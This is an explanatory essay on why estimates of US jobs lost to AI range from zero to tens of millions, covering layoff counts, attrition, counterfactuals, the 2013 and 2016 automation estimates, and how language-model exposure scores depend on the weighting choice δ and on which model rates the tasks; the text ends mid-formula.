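# Why estimates of jobs lost to AI differ by orders of magnitude

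## What it means to say that AI cost a job

Estimates of how many US jobs artificial intelligence (AI) has eliminated, or soon will, range from zero to tens of millions. None of the layoff notices that employers have filed with New York State cites AI. Nationally, employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Chief financial officers expected about 502,000 job losses from AI in 2026. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has forecast that AI will displace 15 million workers over a decade, and about 36 million Americans work in occupations that researchers class as exposed to AI.

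The largest of these figures is about 250 times the smallest nonzero one. Much of that gap comes from counting different things. Layoff notices are legal filings, announced cuts are plans, and the finance chiefs reported what they expected. The 36 million figure counts people who have jobs. Exposure means how much of an occupation's work AI could do or greatly speed up, and a worker in an exposed occupation may keep the job, lose it or get a raise.

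### One firm, several counts

A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees adopts an AI system that drafts replies to customers and processes invoices. Over the next year, the firm lays off 20 people whose work the system now does. Another 30 people quit or retire, and the firm doesn't replace them because the system does their work too. The firm also hires 15 people for new work, such as checking the system's output. At the end of the year, it has 965 employees.

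The firm lost 20, 35 or 50 jobs to AI, depending on what is counted. Twenty workers were displaced, meaning that they lost their jobs because AI does work that they used to do. The firm also did not replace 30 people who left, which is called attrition. Adding these gives 50, which economists call the gross loss, meaning all the jobs that AI removes. Subtracting the 15 jobs that AI created gives a net loss of 35.

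An agency that pays unemployment benefits needs to know about the 20 people who lost their jobs. A student about to graduate has more reason to worry about the 30 openings that never appeared, and the people who would have filled them cannot know it. The 35 is the right number for total employment, but it can leave out a lot of hardship because the 15 recruits may not include any of those 20.

Much of AI's effect on jobs may come through attrition. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites human resource executives who see AI's impact more in merged roles and avoided hiring. A count of layoffs misses both. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a *Fortune* article (Lichtenberg, 2026), makes this point about a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026,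 or about 5,000 a month. Goldman's own model put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

A net loss larger than a gross count looks like a mistake in arithmetic, until one notices that the gross count contains only layoffs. The invented firm has the same pattern, with 20 layoffs and a net loss of 35. (The two Goldman figures also differ in method and period, so attrition need not explain the whole gap.)

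A net figure also depends on whether it covers one firm or the whole country. The firm's figure includes its 15 recruits but not the electricians who built the data center that runs its AI system, who belong in the national figure. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment exposed to data centers has risen 319,000 above the wider construction trend since 2022. Lichtenberg notes that this work ends when the building is finished.

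### Attribution and the counterfactual

In the example so far, AI was the reason for every layoff. If instead sales were falling and the firm would have laid off 10 of the 20 anyway, every answer would change.

| What counts as a lost job | AI caused all 20 layoffs | 10 layoffs would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 20 | 10 |
| Layoffs and unfilled posts | 50 | 40 |
| Layoffs and unfilled posts, minus new hires | 35 | 25 |

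The right-hand column compares actual employment with a counterfactual, the number of people the firm would have employed without AI. Here that number is 990, compared with an actual 965, a difference of 25. But nobody can observe the counterfactual, and a small change in the assumptions behind it can reverse the result. If falling sales would have led the firm to leave the 30 posts empty even without AI, it would have ended the year with 960 people, five fewer than it has now. On that assumption, AI added five jobs, even though the firm laid off 20 people and said AI was the reason.

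An employer, a survey respondent, or a researcher who compares groups of workers can attribute a job loss to AI. Employers know their own decisions best, but they may also want to please investors. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected in January 2026 that some companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", since investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or past over-hiring. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, the firm supported this by noting that output per worker was not accelerating as it should if machines were replacing people on a large scale. That is a fair argument against mass replacement at the time, but it doesn't show which companies were misstating the reasons for their layoffs.

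Even a candid employer may find it hard to say whether AI cost a job, because a layoff can be "because of AI" in more than one sense. Some companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, which SIEPR lists among the likely drivers of recent layoffs. No machine has taken over these workers' tasks, so AI has not displaced them in the sense defined above. But they might well still have their jobs if not for AI, in which case a counterfactual count would include them. Two careful people could therefore agree on every fact about such a layoff and still classify it differently.

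Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. SIEPR finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. These similar increases suggest a general weakening of the job market rather than damage from AI. This comparison measures the change in one group relative to the other. It does not by itself give a total number of jobs lost, and it would miss any harm that AI did to both groups equally.

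### Plans and periods

An announced job cut is one that an employer says it plans to make. It may happen later, in another country, or not at all. For example, CFi.CN reports that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to reduce its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, but the company could change that plan before then.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told *Fortune* about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price but did not carry out. Once investors noticed, the announcements stopped raising share prices. Cappelli thinks many current announcements express a hope that AI will do the work. In the headlines, AI is the cause of the layoffs, but he paraphrases the company's statement as closer to "We expect that AI will cover this work".

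An estimate's horizon is the period it covers, and ignoring it can make two figures look much further apart than they are. Goldman's forecast of 15 million lost jobs is about 105 times the 142,393 announced cuts, but the forecast covers ten years and the count covers eleven months. Spread evenly, the forecast losses would be 125,000 a month, roughly ten times the 13,000 or so announced cuts a month. Losses probably would not come evenly, so a low count today does not refute a high forecast for the 2030s.

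### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists produce the largest estimates by inferring what might happen to jobs from what AI can do. They treat a job as a set of tasks. The US Labor Department's O*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. A customer service representative, for example, might answer routine questions, correct bills, calm angry callers and report faults to engineers. AI might answer routine questions well but report faults badly. Researchers can rate each task and combine the ratings into an exposure score for the occupation.

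Converting an exposure score into a number of lost jobs is harder. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 40 percent of a receptionist's day. A company with ten receptionists could, in principle, rearrange the remaining work into six full-time jobs. A clinic with one receptionist cannot cut four-tenths of a job, so it will probably keep the receptionist and assign them other work. The company may therefore lose four jobs and the clinic none, even though their exposure is the same.

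Whether AI costs jobs also depends on demand. The number of workers an employer needs is its output divided by the output per worker, so employment falls only when productivity grows faster than output. SIEPR describes a study of a large call center in which an AI assistant raised the overall productivity of support agents by 15 percent. If a center with 100 agents got that gain and handled the same number of problems as before, it would need about 87 agents (100 ÷ 1.15), or 13 fewer. If faster service brought in 15 percent more work, it would need all 100, and if it brought in more than that, the center would have to hire.

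The same study shows how AI can change a job without removing it. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled agents did not improve and the quality of their responses fell slightly. Given these results, an employer might hire more inexperienced people or decide it can manage with fewer of them. A large study in Denmark linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that firms had reorganized tasks and working time, with no effect yet on employment, hours or earnings.

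Some exposed work has grown. Software developers are among the most exposed workers in the economy, yet SIEPR reports that online postings for their jobs rose faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. The review also cites research by Ramp, an expense management company, which found that employment at firms adopting business AI tools grew by 10 percent in the following two years. Ramp's result deserves some caution because its customers lean toward technology companies, and firms that spend heavily on new tools may have been going to expand anyway, which is the counterfactual problem again.

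In the invented firm, perhaps 400 of the 1,000 employees work in exposed occupations. An exposure study would count all 400, while a count of displaced workers would include only 20.

### The size of the US labor market

Any of these figures means little without the total number of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the US total at 159.3 million nonfarm payroll jobs in October 2026. Employers then cut 6,000 jobs in November, and revisions lowered the September and October figures by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That leaves about 159.2 million jobs.

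The bureau also surveys households, and by that measure 163.6 million people had jobs in October. The payroll survey counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice. It leaves out farm workers, people employed by private households, and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. The last omission matters for AI because a freelance illustrator who loses every client to an image generator was never in the payroll figures.

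The 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI equal about 0.09% of the 159.2 million jobs. The 15 million jobs in Goldman's forecast would be more than 9%.

The other yardstick is the number of people who lose their jobs in an ordinary month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million workers in October 2026, according to Webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026), a news agency report on the official data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) gives the same figure for September, equal to 1.0 percent of employment. The category covers all separations that the employer initiates, so it includes people fired for poor work. By recent standards 1.6 million is low. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, calculated an average of around 1.8 million a month from 2016 to 2019.

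Public announcements cover only a small part of all layoffs and discharges. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, employers announced 75,321 cuts for all reasons in November 2026, less than 5 percent of the layoffs and discharges in a normal month. The cuts that employers blamed on AI, about 13,000 a month, equal less than 1 percent. These percentages compare only size, since an announced cut may never become a layoff. A small national share can still be a serious loss if it falls on one occupation or town.

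Layoffs are also the smaller of the two main ways people leave jobs. In October, 3.3 million workers quit, about twice as many as employers dismissed, so a company that wants fewer employees can often wait for people to quit. Employers hired 5.4 million people that month, and 5.2 million left. The monthly change in employment is the small difference between these two large flows, and AI could remove tens of thousands of jobs a month without making either look unusual.

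## 47 percent or 9 percent: the automation estimates of 2013 and 2016

The argument over how many jobs machines threaten predates the AI systems that employers now blame for layoffs. In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Three years later, three economists in Germany put the figure at 9 percent in a study for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Applied to the 138 million US jobs that the Oxford study covered, those percentages mean about 65 million and about 12 million jobs at high risk.

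The two teams asked nearly the same question and relied on the same expert judgments about what machines could do, but they used different methods to turn those judgments into a count of jobs.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked which jobs computer-controlled equipment could take over. This equipment included robots and self-driving vehicles as well as software, so their estimate was not about AI alone. They used O*NET descriptions of 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of US jobs.

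With a group of machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each occupation's task list and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons and lawyers got a 0.

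To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET ratings covering work that was hard to automate at the time. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces) and two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts). The other four are social (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).

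They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to predict the labels from the nine ratings. It calculates a number *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when *f* is 0 and 0.7 when *f* is about 0.85. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which gives similar values of *f* to occupations with similar ratings. An occupation that resembles the ones labeled 1 therefore gets a high probability, and one that resembles none of the 70 gets a probability near 0.5.

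Frey and Osborne tested the method by hiding half the labels, training the classifier on the rest and checking its predictions for the hidden half. Over 100 random splits, it averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is good, but it shows only that the classifier can reproduce the experts' opinions. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt some of those opinions. For example, the experts labeled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the O*NET task list for that occupation includes interviewing workers and advising managers.

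Finally, Frey and Osborne classed every occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk and counted the people who worked in those occupations in 2010. These workers made up 47 percent of employment.

The classifier gave retail salespeople a score of 0.92, meaning an estimated 92 percent chance that machines could do the whole occupation. The score is not the share of their work that machines could do, or the share of salespeople who would lose their jobs. Because 0.92 is above the cut-off, every retail salesperson counts toward the 47 percent.

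### What they said about timing

Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could take over the high-risk jobs within an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The pace would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, none of which they modeled.

But Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with machines likely to replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". Many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast. Even an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrongly describes it as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years.

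In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) responded to such readings by writing, "Our study wasn't even a prediction". They compared their estimate to one someone might have made in 1900, when over 40 percent of the US workforce was in agriculture. That share is now less than 2 percent, and the country did not end up with mass unemployment. The comparison is fair, but if the 47 percent has no date attached, no employment figure can show that it was wrong.

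### The effect of the cut-off

Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share with other cut-offs. They left out the self-employed, which is probably why their share at the 0.7 cut-off is 48.2 percent instead of 47.

| Probability needed to count as high risk | Share of US employees at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% |

The occupations and their scores are the same in every row. Nearly a third of employees work in occupations that score between 0.70 and 0.95, and whether they count as high risk depends entirely on the threshold. Frey and Osborne gave no particular reason for setting it at 0.7.

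### How the same scores gave 9 percent

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title often do different work, and that many "high-risk" workers spend part of their time on tasks machines do badly. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that also asks people what they do at work.

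Arntz and colleagues began by giving each US respondent the Frey and Osborne score for their occupation. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so a respondent could have several possible scores. The researchers ran a regression to predict the scores from people's tasks and other characteristics, gave more weight to the possible scores closest to the predictions, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. They then used the regression to predict a score for each person. Only 9 percent of US workers had a predicted score of 70 percent or more.

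The 2016 estimate uses the same cut-off and scores as the 2013 estimate, so its lower figure does not come from a more skeptical view of the technology. Suppose, as an invented example, that an economy has 100 clerks and 100 counselors, and that keeping records scores 0.9 and talking to people scores 0.1. An occupation-level study treats clerks as only keeping records and counselors as only talking to people. If a survey finds that most of them do some of both, each worker's score becomes an average of the two, weighted by hours.

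| Workers | Share of week spent on records | Score by occupation | Score by own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clerks | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80 clerks | 60% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 80 counselors | 40% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 20 counselors | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.5 either way, but the number of workers above 0.7 falls from 100 to 20, or from 50 percent of the workforce to 10 percent. The 80 clerks at 0.58 drop out of the count because it includes only workers above 0.7, even though machines could still take over more than half of their work.

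The actual regression works less directly than weighting hours, but it also moved people's estimated risk toward the middle. Arntz and colleagues cite bookkeeping and accounting clerks as evidence that work varies within occupations. Frey and Osborne gave this occupation a 98 percent probability of automation, but in another survey only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The figure for retail salespeople was only 4 percent.

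This is good evidence that the jobs involve dealing with people, but not that machines can't replace the workers. Frey and Osborne had already noted that a cashier's work requires face-to-face contact and that self-service technology had largely replaced it anyway. A store can automate checkout without a machine that talks to customers if they are willing to scan their own groceries.

### Objections to the 9 percent

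In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey made the more damaging criticism that the regression used workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks. A taxi driver with a doctorate would therefore get a lower risk score than one without, although a self-driving car could replace either. One could answer that income picks up some of what the survey missed, since a better-paid accountant probably does different work from a badly paid one, but this defense is weaker for taxi drivers.

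They also doubted that work within most occupations, including truck driving, varies enough to explain so large a gap. Even where tasks vary, employers can reorganize the work to suit the machine. The tasks of farm laborers in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries still adopted the tractor.

Coelli and Borland criticize the 47 percent, but they also doubt that variation within occupations explains the 9 percent. They suspect that many high-risk jobs disappeared from the lower estimate because the survey sorts all workers into just 39 broad groups. Frey and Osborne scored retail salespeople at 0.92 and their supervisors at 0.28. If a survey puts both in one group and its questions don't separate them well, a regression will give both an intermediate score, and the salespeople may fall below the high-risk cut-off.

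If that is right, 9 percent is probably too low as a measure of what the experts thought machines could do. But the 47 percent estimate still depends on 70 subjective labels and an arbitrary cut-off.

### The OECD's later figures

In 2018, the OECD published *Automation, skills use and training*, in which Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries were highly automatable. High risk still meant a probability above 70 percent, but they used a different model to calculate the probabilities. They based it on the tasks that Frey and Osborne's experts had considered hard to automate, and left out demographic traits such as sex. They also used finer occupational categories, which came from the Canadian part of the survey, according to Quintini (2019).

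The rise from 9 to 14 percent is not a good measure of the change in the United States, because the 14 percent is an international average. The US figure was 10 percent, according to Hyee, who summarizes the research in an OECD chapter. The OECD estimate also depended on the cut-off, as the earlier ones had. IZA World of Labor (2018) reports that a further 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so a cut-off of 50 percent would have raised the OECD estimate to 46 percent, close to the 47 percent estimate it was meant to correct.

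The OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2023 gave a third figure, 27 percent. This time, experts rated how easily machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities, instead of judging whole occupations. An occupation was at high risk if it relied heavily on the skills they considered easy to automate. The experts were also judging newer technology. The increase from 14 to 27 percent therefore reflects both a change in what machines can do and a change in what "high risk" means, so it does not show that the risk nearly doubled.

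### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with US employment growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label did, since occupations with higher scores tended to grow more slowly.

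But economists could already predict this more simply by sorting jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental, as they had done for years. Once Coelli and Borland took those categories into account, the 2013 scores added no reliable information. Some scores also look poor in hindsight. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

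Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, tested the OECD's risk scores in 21 countries, using data from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by only 6 percent in high-risk jobs, compared with 18 percent in low-risk jobs. But employment grew in every country, and countries with more high-risk jobs did no worse than the others. The scores seem to have been better at predicting which jobs would grow slowly than how many would disappear.

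The Bureau of Labor Statistics article followed 27 occupations that writers on automation often cite as examples, a different set from Frey and Osborne's high-risk list. Total employment in the 27 occupations grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than employment overall. The number of telemarketers halved, but it had already fallen by 37 percent in the decade before. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew by 9 percent, although truck driving is the standard example of a job that self-driving vehicles would eliminate.

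None of these comparisons refutes the claim that machines could eventually do the work, and all of them end by 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. The 2013 scores also fit recent AI poorly. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 0.038 probability of automation and developers of software applications 0.042, because such work requires originality. Software developers are now among the workers most exposed to AI, and occupations rank very differently on scores designed for language models.

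Those newer scores may not be reliable on their own either. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues that compared a decade of such measures, including Frey and Osborne's. The measures agreed only weakly, some pointed in opposite directions, and none predicted unemployment risk well on its own. A combination of five did better, explaining about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations.

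## 5.5 million or 74 million: scoring which jobs AI could affect

The most widely used exposure scores for language models date from 2023. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two other institutions rated whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots, could greatly speed up the tasks in nearly every US occupation. Their scores put either 5.5 million or 74.1 million Americans in highly exposed occupations, depending on how much credit the formula gives to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software, which may not exist yet.

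### How the 2023 study rated tasks

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether an LLM would at least halve the time a worker needs for each task, with no loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work "would not notice or care about LLM assistance".

This test is easier to pass than the one behind the 2013 estimate of 47 percent, for which experts judged whether machines could do every task in an occupation. If an LLM lets a lawyer draft contracts twice as fast, that task counts as exposed even though the lawyer still does it. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one.

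Each task got one of four labels, and each label earns a certain amount of credit.

| Label | Meaning | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | 0 |
| E1 | An LLM chatbot alone would halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | The chatbot alone would not be enough, but more software built on top of it could halve the time | δ |
| E3 | The time could be halved if the system could also handle images | δ |

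The weight δ (delta) ranges from 0 to 1. Eloundou and colleagues used 0.5 in their main measure, reasoning that employers would need to invest further before they could speed up E2 and E3 tasks. They also reported results with δ at 0 as a lower bound and at 1 as an upper bound. By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed at the lower bound, and up to 49 percent had at least half exposed at the upper bound. The widely cited 19 percent comes from setting δ to 0.5.

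The 50 percent time saving is also a choice. Eloundou and colleagues called it "somewhat arbitrary" and said they picked it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret.

The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew what LLMs could do but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which the study lists as a limitation. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated the tasks separately and gave the same label as the human raters about 66 percent of the time.

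On the narrower question of whether a chatbot alone would be enough, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 81 percent of tasks. Both answered yes for only about 15 percent of tasks, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent by answering at random at that rate.

### One occupation by hand

Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging the credit for its tasks, with double weight for tasks that O*NET lists as "core" rather than "supplemental". Here is the calculation for an invented insurance clerk with five tasks.

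| Task | Weight | Label | Weight × credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to policyholders | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Check claims against company records | 2 | E2 | 2δ |
| Interview claimants in person | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Sort photographs of damage | 1 | E3 | δ |
| Open and file paper mail | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 8, so the clerk's exposure score is:

(2 + 2δ + δ) / 8 = 0.25 + 0.375δ

The score is 0.25 if δ is 0, about 0.44 if δ is 0.5, and about 0.63 if δ is 1.

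As with the 2013 estimate, turning scores into a number of workers requires a cut-off, commonly 0.5 here. The clerk's score exceeds 0.5 when δ is greater than two-thirds. If 100,000 people have this job, moving δ above two-thirds raises the count of exposed clerks from zero to 100,000, although nothing about the clerks or the technology has changed.

The weights are also crude, because a core task that fills most of the day counts no more than one that takes ten minutes. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gave "some curious results", such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

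### The same scores with a different δ

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how much δ matters nationally. They took the 2023 scores based on GPT-4's ratings and counted the workers in occupations that scored above 0.5, using May 2021 employment data that covered about 131 million workers.

With δ at 0, the count is 5.5 million, or about 4 percent of those workers. At the usual value of 0.5 it is 36.2 million, or 28 percent, and at 1 it is 74.1 million, or 57 percent. All three counts use the same labels, so they reflect the same opinion about what AI can do.

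The cut-off exaggerates the effect of δ. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the average exposure of US workers rises a little less than fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.56, while the number of workers above the cut-off rises more than thirteenfold. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.5 moves occupations with almost 26 million workers above the cut-off.

### A newer index with seven models

Mouchel and colleagues also built their own index. They had seven language models from six developers label all 18,796 combinations of task and occupation in O*NET. Anyone can download these models, so other researchers can repeat the work.

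The labels and the 50 percent test stayed the same, but the imagined AI system was more capable than the one in 2023. It could browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage email using the worker's own accounts, but it had no custom connections to an employer's internal systems.

The researchers gave each model a description of the task, up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, and survey data on working conditions, such as how often people in the occupation talk face to face. They told the model to split the task into two to five parts and choose a label based on the part that takes up most of the time. This instruction keeps a task from counting as exposed just because AI could help with a small piece of it. To combine tasks into occupations, the researchers weighted each task by its estimated working time.

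They published two versions of the index. The first weights the seven models equally. The second sets the weights so that the scores fit data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| δ | 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
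| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Whether the new index gives a higher or lower count than the old one depends on δ. Both versions of the new index give a higher count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores if only direct exposure counts, but a far lower one if exposure that needs additional software counts in full. Someone who reads only the fitted version's count in the row for 0.5 would conclude that the 2023 study overestimated exposure, while someone who reads only the first row would conclude the opposite.

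This is because the new raters used the labels differently. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, the labels that depend on what future software might add. The seven newer models put only 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven also gave more tasks than GPT-4 did the E1 label, which covers what AI could do on its own.

Other choices change the count even when δ stays at 0.5. When Mouchel and colleagues removed the passages, the survey data and the instruction to split up each task, the equal-weights count rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million. They removed all three at once, so their experiment can't show which one kept the scores down.

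Fitting the index to Claude use lowers the count, partly because the target was zero for the roughly 92 percent of tasks that Claude users had not done often enough to register. The best fit therefore favors whichever model gives the lowest scores. Alibaba's Qwen3 ended up with 51 percent of the total weight, and two of the seven models got none. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equal-weights version for describing what AI can do rather than how people use it.

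Scores for individual occupations can change a lot. Court reporters fall from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to 0.21 in the fitted index, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. In general, the biggest drops are in jobs that involve physical work or real-time interaction, and the biggest increases are in jobs that involve analysis and documents. At a cut-off of 0.5, court reporters go from exposed to not exposed, but paralegals count as exposed both times, so their increase doesn't change the headcount.

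It is hard to say which score for court reporters is more accurate, because the two studies used different models, instructions and assumptions about the AI system, and nobody with experience of the work has checked the new labels. The seven models are also fairly small, and Mouchel and colleagues suspect that this makes the labels conservative about what larger systems can do. The fitted index gives an effective label of E0 to nearly a quarter of the tasks that people were using Claude for. Those labels may still be correct, since a tool can be useful without halving the time a task takes, but a low score does not show that people aren't using AI for the work.

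These differences could affect who gets help. Under the 2023 scores, 4.7 percent of workers in the lowest-paid fifth are in occupations that score above 0.5. Under the fitted index, only 0.5 percent are, while the share in the highest-paid fifth rises from 34 to 38 percent. A retraining program that used the fitted index instead of the 2023 scores to find exposed workers would spend more of its money on people who are already well paid.

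### Why no data can settle δ

Suppose everyone agrees that a hospital could halve the time its staff spend on discharge paperwork by connecting an LLM to its records system, but has not done so. An agency deciding whom to retrain this year might reasonably give this task no credit, while a university designing a degree for people who will work until 2070 might give it full credit. More information about LLMs would not prove either wrong, because they want the score for different purposes. Mouchel and colleagues therefore call δ a normative choice.

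Progress in AI doesn't settle what δ should be either. If ordinary chatbots gain an ability that used to require extra software, the tasks that depend on it move from E2 to E1 and get full credit whatever δ is, but the credit for the remaining E2 tasks still depends on the choice of δ.

Choosing the δ that makes exposure scores match actual AI use most closely doesn't work well, as Mouchel and colleagues' results show. The correlation with Claude use is highest at δ = 0.5 for the 2023 scores, at 0.25 for the fitted index and at 0 for the equal-weights index. For the fitted index, the correlation barely changes between δ = 0 and δ = 0.5.

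Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, made a similar attempt with a survey of British workers. Nine language models scored the workers' activities, and the researchers compared how strongly direct exposure and exposure that needs extra software predicted whether people reported using AI at work. With their main model, exposure that needs extra software predicted use about a third as strongly as direct exposure, which suggests a δ of about 0.33. But for six of the nine models, the margin of error included 0.5. One model's scores implied a δ of 2.04, which would mean that a task is twice as exposed when AI needs extra software to speed it up.

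Even a precise estimate from this survey would describe AI use in 2023 and 2024, before companies had much time to build such software. No one could use it to determine how much weight to give software that might appear later.

Henseke and colleagues describe a δ of 0.5 as a scenario in which about half of the technically feasible integrations come into use in the near term. On this reading, δ is a forecast that could be tested if it had a fixed date. But Eloundou and colleagues attached no date to their δ and said they were not predicting how quickly employers would adopt LLMs. Until someone supplies a date, it is better to report the count for several values of δ, as Mouchel and colleagues do.

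### Different language models give different scores

The choice of δ matters more because raters disagree on the labels. Many later studies use GPT-4's ratings from 2023, which researchers could naturally update by asking a newer model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the 2023 instructions and identical task descriptions.

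The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of task labels, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a later study that cites these results. With the same formula, average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference. The choice of model also changed the apparent effect of AI on local employment, from a clear loss with one model to a small gain, indistinguishable from zero, with another.

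Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study, adds that one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51 percent that way. The models' rankings of occupations also "barely correlate". For example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

(The range of 14 to 51 percent has itself caused some confusion. It refers to the average share of a job's tasks, but IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion article by Yin, gives it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure.)

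The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, as Lund and colleagues point out in their review of exposure scores. The scores were more consistent for work that is purely physical or purely linguistic. This makes sense, because a written task list describes a translator's work better than a site manager's. The scores are therefore least reliable when it isn't already fairly obvious whether AI could affect a job.

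A single model can give different answers about the same job. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and more than 20 percent of the labels changed. When the models also received news and research passages and information about the occupation, fewer than 1.6 percent did. Giving models evidence seems to make their answers much more stable, although stable answers can still be wrong.

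Yin and colleagues' more basic objection is that using AI to score its own reach is circular. A new model's scores may differ from the old model's because it is more capable, because it rates its capabilities differently, or both. If average exposure rises from 0.35 to 0.51 after an update, nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the increase is real progress.

### Counting the tasks people use AI for

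Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to avoid some of these problems by looking at what people do with AI. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, they matched records of Claude use from August and November 2025 to the tasks in O*NET and called the result "observed exposure".

A task gets an observed exposure of zero if it appears fewer than 100 times in the work-related records, or if the 2023 study labeled it E0. Otherwise, its score is:

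0.5 + 0.5 × (share of uses that are automated)

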